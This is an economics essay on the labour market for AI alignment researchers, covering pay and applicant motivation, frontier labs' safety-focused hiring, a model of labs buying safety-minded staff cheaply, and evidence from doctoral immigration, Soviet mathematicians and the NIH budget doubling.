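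Field experiments mostly support the critics. In places where the Mexican government advertised a higher wage, applicants were more intelligent, had earned more in previous jobs, and were more motivated by public service. Dal Bó and colleagues explain this with a model in which the effect of pay depends on how ability and motivation are correlated. If they are unrelated, higher pay attracts abler applicants but lowers their average motivation. If the ablest people also tend to be the most motivated, low pay reduces both the ability and the motivation of the applicants.

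In an experiment in Zambia, the government presented a new health job either as a civil service career or as a way of "doing good". According to *Do-Gooders and Go-Getters*, people attracted by the career message had more skills and ambition than those attracted by "doing good", and they delivered more services. A later paper on the experiment found that the career message attracted less altruistic applicants, but only among the less talented. The government hired the most talented, so it did not have to hire less altruistic people.

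Neither experiment involved salaries close to a frontier lab's. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) cites a source who said Amodei was worried about new staff joining Anthropic for the money. The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI’s biggest salaries* says Anthropic reportedly pays more than any other lab, and argues that labs can't use pay to distinguish between candidates when they all offer millions.

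Anthropic instead tries to test applicants' commitment to safety in an interview. One applicant told Axios that the interviewer had asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Another candidate admitted that they would be unhappy, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. Candidates can be coached to give the approved answer, and giving it requires no sacrifice, so commitment is easier to fake in an interview than by taking a job for $100,000 less.

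A nonprofit with many capable junior applicants can therefore reasonably offer moderate pay to learn something about their motives, provided people can live on it. For senior posts, moderate pay looks like a mistake, because there are too few candidates to exclude those whose financial obligations require a higher salary. Higher pay won't always attract senior people either. According to one participant in an online discussion of alignment hiring, people had offered leading academics more than $500,000 a year to work on alignment, and many had refused.

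### Can a lab buy safety-minded staff for almost nothing?

Gabriel Alfour, a critic of the AI companies, argues that they can do far more to exploit commitment than offer slightly lower salaries. His *It will cost you nothing to "bribe" a Utilitarian* is a joke written as a mathematical proof, but he says it describes something real. A utilitarian here is someone who chooses whatever action leads to the best results.

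In the model, an AI company wants to hire a certain number of safety-minded people because their presence makes it look responsible to governments and the public. Each could get a comparable job elsewhere, so the company offers a "safety premium", which we can think of as whatever it gives up for the sake of safety in return for their joining.

Suppose the company needs 50 such people and values the improved reputation at $100 million. If the 50 negotiated together, they could demand safety measures costing up to $2 million per person. Instead, the company approaches them one at a time and offers each an extra $1 of spending on safety. Each candidate accepts, reasoning that refusing would achieve nothing, and the company pays $50 in total for a benefit it values at $100 million.

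Alfour borrowed the idea from an argument about cryptocurrencies. If an attacker credibly promises to buy enough coins to take control of a currency, the coins will become worthless. Each owner is then better off selling at any price above zero, even though the owners would do better if they all refused.

The model's near-zero figure is the premium over the market rate, not the whole salary. The company must still pay the market rate, which could be $500,000, because the candidates have comparable jobs available elsewhere.

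The argument also requires that no single person's refusal matters. With 500 suitable people, the company can move on to the next candidate, but if only 50 exist, any one of them can stop it from reaching its target by refusing, and $1 is no longer enough. The model is therefore more plausible for juniors, who have many potential replacements, than for senior researchers.

The model also assumes that the fifty-first hire is worth nothing to the company and that the first 50 matter only for its reputation. Labs use safety researchers to test models and develop safeguards, too. If this work reduces risk, a researcher who joins for a tiny premium may still do a lot of good. Alfour thinks such people often produce no measurable improvement in safety, but the model assumes this without proving it.

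One reader objected that several AI companies exist, and they must bid against each other unless they collude. A baker can charge almost as much as a customer is willing to pay, unless other bakers compete for that customer. Similarly, a lab that offers a $1 premium will lose candidates to a lab that offers $2.

Whether this works depends on the number of candidates. If two labs need 50 people each and there are only 60, at least one will fall short, so both have a reason to raise their offers. If there are 150, both can fill their posts at $1. Alfour replied that an influx of safety researchers willing to work for the companies will push the premium down, however many companies there are. He gave the example of 80,000 Hours, which he said had worked to increase this supply and took pride in placing people at DeepMind and Anthropic. He is right about the direction, but the premium falls almost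 to zero only if there are more suitable people than the labs need.

Labs do bid for some researchers. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, compares the market to a professional sports draft. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that after Meta's recruiting campaign, OpenAI told its staff it was "recalibrating" their pay. But these reports are about elite AI researchers in general, and they don't show labs offering stronger safety commitments to attract people who care about safety. That kind of bidding would refute the model.

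Safety-minded staff could also bargain together. Another participant suggested that if the public benefits from the researchers' work, as many of them as possible should be in the labs, but if it benefits from what the labs concede to get them, they should form a union and restrict entry. The Next Web reports that more than 1,300 lab employees signed a letter warning that AI development could outpace people's ability to control it, so they are able to organise. Turning down a job or threatening to resign would be a much bigger sacrifice than signing a letter.

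## Checking the calculation against other scientific labour markets

The pay calculation relied on guessed elasticities, which we can check against studies of other scientists. Economists have measured what happened to American researchers when many more researchers arrived at once, and when the government suddenly spent much more on research.

### How to borrow an estimate

If a study finds that a 10 per cent increase in the number of hospital pharmacists lowers their pay by 5 per cent, the wage formula implies that η and ε add up to 2 for pharmacists. To use that figure for junior alignment researchers, we have to ask how the two markets differ.

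A fixed number of posts makes η low, and good jobs elsewhere make ε high. When training is slow, ε stays low until new people graduate. Hiring also depends on where the money comes from, because a firm with growing sales can keep hiring, while a laboratory on a grant depends on its funder.

Suppose η and ε are both 1 for pharmacists. Suppose also that juniors in alignment have the same ε but an η of 0.6, because a shortage of supervisors limits many of their posts. The sum of the two elasticities is then 1.6 instead of 2, so 10 per cent more juniors would cut pay by about 6 per cent instead of 5. The study gives only the sum for pharmacists, so dividing it between η and ε requires some knowledge of their market.

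### When more scientists arrive

Foreign students earned a growing share of American doctorates in the late twentieth century, but the timing and size of the growth varied by field. Their share in electrical engineering rose from about 19 per cent in 1970 to 40 per cent in 1985 and then levelled off. In biology it rose only after 1982, and in psychology it never got far above 5 per cent. Borjas (2009), in *Immigration in High-Skill Labor Markets*, used these differences to compare graduates who faced a lot of new competition with those who faced less. He counted doctorates in 22 fields using a survey of nearly everyone who earned a doctorate between 1968 and 2000. His earnings data came from a second survey, which covered about 30,000 doctorate holders in each round between 1993 and 2001.

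When foreign students increased the number of new doctorates in a field by 10 per cent, American-born people who graduated in that field at about the same time earned 3 to 4 per cent less. Foreign-born graduates lost about as much. These figures imply that η and ε add up to between 2.5 and 3.3. If the same were true of alignment, 20 per cent more juniors would cut pay by 5 to 7 per cent, near the bottom of the 5 to 17 per cent range from the earlier scenarios.

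Much of the loss came from people taking lower-paid jobs. In fields with a large influx, more graduates became postdocs, and postdocs under 40 earned $36,000 on average, compared with $65,900 for other doctorate holders of that age. When Borjas left postdocs out of the calculation, the loss from a 10 per cent influx shrank from 3.1 to 1.3 per cent. Comparing only the salaries of regular research posts would therefore have missed more than half of the effect.

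The true effect may have been larger. Foreign students probably preferred fields where demand was strong, as Borjas points out, and strong demand would have masked some of the fall in pay. His method also compares people who graduated at different times in the same field. An employer can replace a chemist who graduated in 1985 with one who graduated in 1990 more easily than it can do without chemists, so pay might fall further if the number of chemists of every age rose.

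Other evidence points to a smaller effect. Borjas found a loss of only 1.7 per cent when he measured the influx with the earnings survey, though he thinks that measure contains more errors. Richard Freeman, a labour economist at Harvard, had earlier estimated that a 10 per cent increase in the number of engineers cut their pay by 1 to 2 per cent.

The separate estimate for computer science, the field closest to alignment, is a loss of 1.4 per cent, but it is probably unreliable. Borjas warns that the estimates for single fields leave out important influences, such as changes in demand. The same method also implies that 10 per cent more economists would raise economists' pay by 35 per cent, which is hard to believe.

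Computer science is more useful as an example of growing demand. Between 1993 and 2001 foreign students increased the number of computer scientists with doctorates by 36 per cent, which by his main estimate should have cut their pay by nearly 10 per cent. Their real pay rose by about 24 per cent, presumably because technology companies wanted so many of them. Pay in a field can therefore rise even while the supply of qualified people grows rapidly, although in this case it would have risen more without the influx.

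American mathematics had no such boom when Soviet mathematicians arrived. Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), counted 336 who moved to the United States after communism fell, joining about 29,000 Americans who had published in mathematics. That is an increase of only about 1 per cent, so the wage formula would predict almost no effect on pay.

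The newcomers were unusually productive, however, and competed for a small number of openings. In 1991–92 citizens of the former Soviet Union and Eastern Europe took 13 per cent of new faculty jobs in mathematics. Unemployment among new American doctorates in mathematics reached 12 per cent in 1991, and the American Mathematical Society named highly qualified recent immigrants as a leading cause. Federal funding for university mathematics fell slightly in real terms during the 1990s. When Harvard's president and the head of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations to help bring Soviet mathematicians into American posts, all of them refused.

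Soviet and American mathematicians had worked apart for decades and specialised in different subjects. Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. Borjas and Doran could therefore compare Americans whose earlier work overlapped with Soviet research to those whose work did not. They estimate that complete overlap would have reduced a mathematician's output by about 2.2 papers between 1992 and 2008, when the average American published 6.8.

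Complete overlap also raised the chance of giving up publishing in any given year by about 50 per cent. It roughly tripled that chance for mathematicians with less than ten years' experience, but had no clear effect on more experienced ones. Young mathematicians were also more likely to change university if theirs had hired a Soviet émigré, but older ones were not.

The adjustment in mathematics came through jobs and departures, mostly among young mathematicians. Borjas and Doran did not measure pay, which may also have fallen. Some of those who stopped publishing may have kept their teaching posts, and others may have left for well-paid work elsewhere. The loss of 2.2 papers is an extreme case, since even the most prolific Americans' research overlapped only partly with Soviet research.

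In the supervision model, experienced newcomers create jobs for juniors, but this assumes that employers have money for more senior posts and can't fill them. Mathematics differed because posts were scarce, so an experienced arrival took one that a younger person might have had. The émigrés were good supervisors, and their students went on to publish more than other students at the same universities. However, this gain was smaller than the total loss among students whose American advisers worked on Soviet-style subjects.

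The Soviet case also shows that it is easy to misuse the wage formula, because an influx that is small compared with the whole field can be large compared with its vacancies. If 20 experienced people join a field of 1,000 that has 40 openings a year, they increase the workforce by 2 per cent but could take half of that year's jobs.

### When more money arrives

Goolsbee argues that government research money raises scientists' pay, starting from the fact that most research spending goes on salaries. He used earnings data from the Current Population Survey, a large American household survey, and found that government spending raised pay most for scientists connected with defence, such as physicists and aeronautical engineers. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a journalist's account of the study, also lists mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers. We wouldn't expect a strong economy alone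 to concentrate the gains among people the Pentagon needed.

If officials thought a budget increase had paid for 100 more researchers' worth of work, and their estimate was 30 to 50 per cent too high, as his correction implies, the true figure would be between 67 and 77.

This is a much smaller correction than in the scenario where doubled funding added only 20 senior alignment researchers instead of 100. The scenario with an ε of 3, which added 76, is close to the top of his range. But we can't use his result to choose between the scenarios, because they doubled all the money for a small group at once, whereas the American government was only one of several buyers of scientists' time.

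The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favours more public research, disputes the idea that government money crowds out private research. Its *Five Free Market Myths About Increasing Federal Research Funding* (2021) argues that public money attracts industry funding, because companies build on the discoveries. Both effects could be real. If public research encourages companies to do more of their own, they will need more scientists, which would push pay up further until universities had trained more.

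In the best-known recent surge in American research funding, the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of biomedical research, rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to about $27 billion in 2003. It then almost stopped growing, and by 2007 it had lost about 11 per cent of its purchasing power at biomedical research prices. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) examines how this affected scientists' careers.

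Senior biomedical scientists run the laboratories, and postdocs and graduate students do most of the experiments. During the boom the number of postdocs, many of them from abroad, rose quickly, but the number of scientists leading their own projects barely changed. Freeman and Van Reenen estimate that 20 to 30 per cent of postdocs in the 2000s could expect academic research positions, down from about three-quarters in the 1970s.

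The trouble became obvious when the money levelled off, because the people trained during the boom now wanted grants of their own.

| NIH research grants | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals for new projects | 18,738 | 22,150 |
| New projects funded | 4,526 | 3,612 |
| Success rate for first-time applicants | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| Success rate for previously funded applicants | 35.1% | 23.6% |

Some of the increase in proposals came from the same people applying more often. Successful applicants for new projects had submitted 1.7 proposals per award in 2003 and 2.1 in 2007. As with fellowships, a falling success rate can therefore exaggerate how much the number of competitors has grown.

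Freeman and Van Reenen explain the boom and bust with an equation that economists use for investment in machinery:

K(t) = I(t) + (1 − δ)·K(t−1).

K is the number of working scientists, I is the number of newly trained ones who join them, and δ here is the share who leave each year. Suppose a field has 1,000 scientists and 5 per cent leave annually, so it needs 50 newcomers a year to stay the same size. A funder decides to expand it to 1,500 over five years. In the fifth year the field needs 170 newcomers, 100 to grow and 70 to replace those who leave. In the sixth year it has reached its target and needs only 75, so openings for newcomers fall by more than half even though the budget hasn't been cut.

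They recommend increasing research budgets slowly and keeping some money aside for bad years. But the evidence against the NIH's fast expansion is limited, because nobody knows what would have happened without it and the imbalance was already growing. There were 54 postdocs for every 100 tenured life scientists in 1987 and 77 by 1999, when the boom had barely begun. The expansion probably made an existing problem worse. They also did not estimate how much scientists' salaries changed, so the case is better evidence about jobs than about pay.

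### Why supply arrives late

Scientific labour markets can overshoot even when funding is steady, without the political bad luck that the NIH had. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, the United States suddenly wanted many more engineers and physicists. According to Freeman and Salzman, the economists Kenneth Arrow and William Capron attributed the resulting shortages to demand rising faster than the market could adjust. Kuehn and Salzman add that engineering requires a long and fixed course of study and that firms can't easily find substitutes for engineers, so pay may climb steeply while the market adjusts.

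Freeman built this delay into what economists call a cobweb model. Students choose a subject based on current pay. High pay attracts a large class, which pushes pay down when it graduates years later. Low pay then discourages the next students, and eventually there are too few graduates again.

QuantEcon's *Rosen Schooling Model* describes a similar market with a stock of engineers N, a number of new students n, a wage w and k periods of schooling. If a share d of engineers leaves each year, then

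N(t) = (1 − d)·N(t−1) + n(t−k).

To apply this to junior alignment researchers, suppose 300 of them earn $150,000 each, and every year 10 per cent leave and 30 newcomers replace them. Funders then permanently raise the total budget for juniors' pay by half, from $45 million to $67.5 million, and employers spend all of it. The number of people who start training rises with the square of current pay, so 10 per cent higher pay attracts 21 per cent more new trainees.

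| Years after the increase | Pay with five years' training | Juniors | Pay with one year's training | Juniors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $225,000 | 300 | $225,000 | 300 |
| 5 | $200,000 | 338 | $177,000 | 382 |
| 10 | $146,000 | 462 | $173,000 | 391 |
| 15 | $164,000 | 411 | $172,000 | 393 |

This field can support about 393 juniors at $172,000 in the long run. If training takes five years, five classes in a row enrol while pay is $225,000, each more than twice as large as classes were before. By the tenth year the field has 69 more juniors than it can support in the long run, and pay is lower than it was before the funders increased their spending. If training takes one year, people see pay fall as each class arrives, and the number of juniors never exceeds the long-run level.

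The difference would be greater if funders returned to the old budget in the fifth year, as might happen when a wave of donations ends. Students who had already enrolled would keep graduating, and if training took five years, pay would fall to $99,000 by the ninth year. If training took one year, pay would fall to $118,000 at once but recover to $138,000 by the ninth year.

The example assumes that students expect today's pay to last, which is the weakest part of the cobweb model. In *The Engineering Labor Market*, Ryoo and Rosen (2004) agree with Freeman that students respond strongly to career prospects, but find that a model in which students try to forecast the demand for engineers fits the American data reasonably well. If students in the example realised that pay would settle at $172,000, 39 a year would start training instead of 67 or 68, and there would be no glut.

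Sensible students can still be wrong about the future. Elias Zerhouni, then director of the NIH, said that even in the worst scenario people had not expected the agency's budget to fall behind inflation. Someone who thought carefully about the job market before starting a doctorate in 2000 could still have graduated into the squeeze. Ryoo and Rosen's reply gives us less reason to expect regular cycles, but a field can still be squeezed if its main funder changes its plans.

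Short training does offer some protection against large changes in pay. In an appendix, the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, argued that temporary visas for skilled immigrants let employers change the number of engineers within about a year, which makes the cycles faster and the changes in pay smaller. A fellowship in alignment could have the same effect, because a programmer who applies this year may be looking for a research job next year.

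However, a fellowship lasts only months because most fellows already have years of training in computer science or a related subject. Supply can grow this quickly only for junior posts, and only while there are enough people with that training to recruit. After a rise in funding, the supply of junior researchers could catch up within a year or two, while senior researchers could remain scarce for much longer.

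### Which findings apply to alignment

The four markets differ from each other in the features that affect pay.

| Market | Training | Posts | Main source of money | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign doctoral students | Years | Grew in some fields | Universities, firms and government | Hard to change field |
| Soviet mathematicians | Arrived fully trained | Almost fixed | Universities and federal grants | Limited for specialists |
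| Government research money | Years | Grew with spending | Government | Private firms wanted the same people |
| NIH doubling | Years | Postdocs grew much faster than project leaders | Mainly one public funder | Mostly research outside universities |

Borjas's estimate suits junior researchers who could also get ordinary machine learning jobs. They can leave alignment more easily than a chemist can leave chemistry, which should make the effect on pay smaller. But the doctorate holders he studied could work for a wide range of employers, while many junior alignment posts depend on a few supervisors, which should make the effect larger. Since these differences work in opposite directions, the 5 to 7 per cent pay cut his estimate implies for 20 per cent more juniors is a reasonable check on the 11 per cent cut calculated from the mixture of employers, but not a reason to replace it.

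His finding about postdocs probably applies to alignment better than his percentage does. A surplus of alignment researchers could lead more people to do a second or third fellowship or take short contracts, even if nobody in a permanent job earns less. Any survey of pay should therefore include fellows and people on temporary grants.

Mathematics is a good guide to theoretical alignment research, where there are few posts and few other employers want the same skills. An experienced mathematician who joins a small theory group with no money to grow may well take a job from a younger one. Mathematics is a poor comparison for the rest of the field, because philanthropic spending is rising and some employers have senior posts they can't fill.

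The NIH case is closer to the current situation in alignment, where one large funder is expanding quickly and newcomers are easier to recruit than people who can lead them. Juniors are at risk when growth slows, even if the budget stays high. Success rates for grants and fellowships would probably fall first, since salaries change more slowly. Most of the NIH's postdocs had to find research jobs outside universities, and junior alignment researchers might likewise end up working on other things.

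None of these studies covers employers like the frontier labs. Anthropic alone spends several times as much on its staff as Coefficient Giving does on AI grants, so pay for people the labs would hire depends mostly on the labs. Larger grants to nonprofits would raise those people's pay less than Goolsbee's results suggest, but nonprofits may have to pay more whenever the labs expand, even if their own grants haven't grown. Goolsbee's warning applies more directly to senior people whose skills are useful mainly for alignment.

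The labs also make it easier to leave alignment research. A young mathematician who couldn't get a post in 1992 might have stopped doing research altogether, but an alignment researcher who can train large models could take a job making them more capable, perhaps at the same company and on the same salary scale. Alignment salaries could then hold up during a surplus, because people who would otherwise have competed for alignment jobs would have moved to capabilities research.
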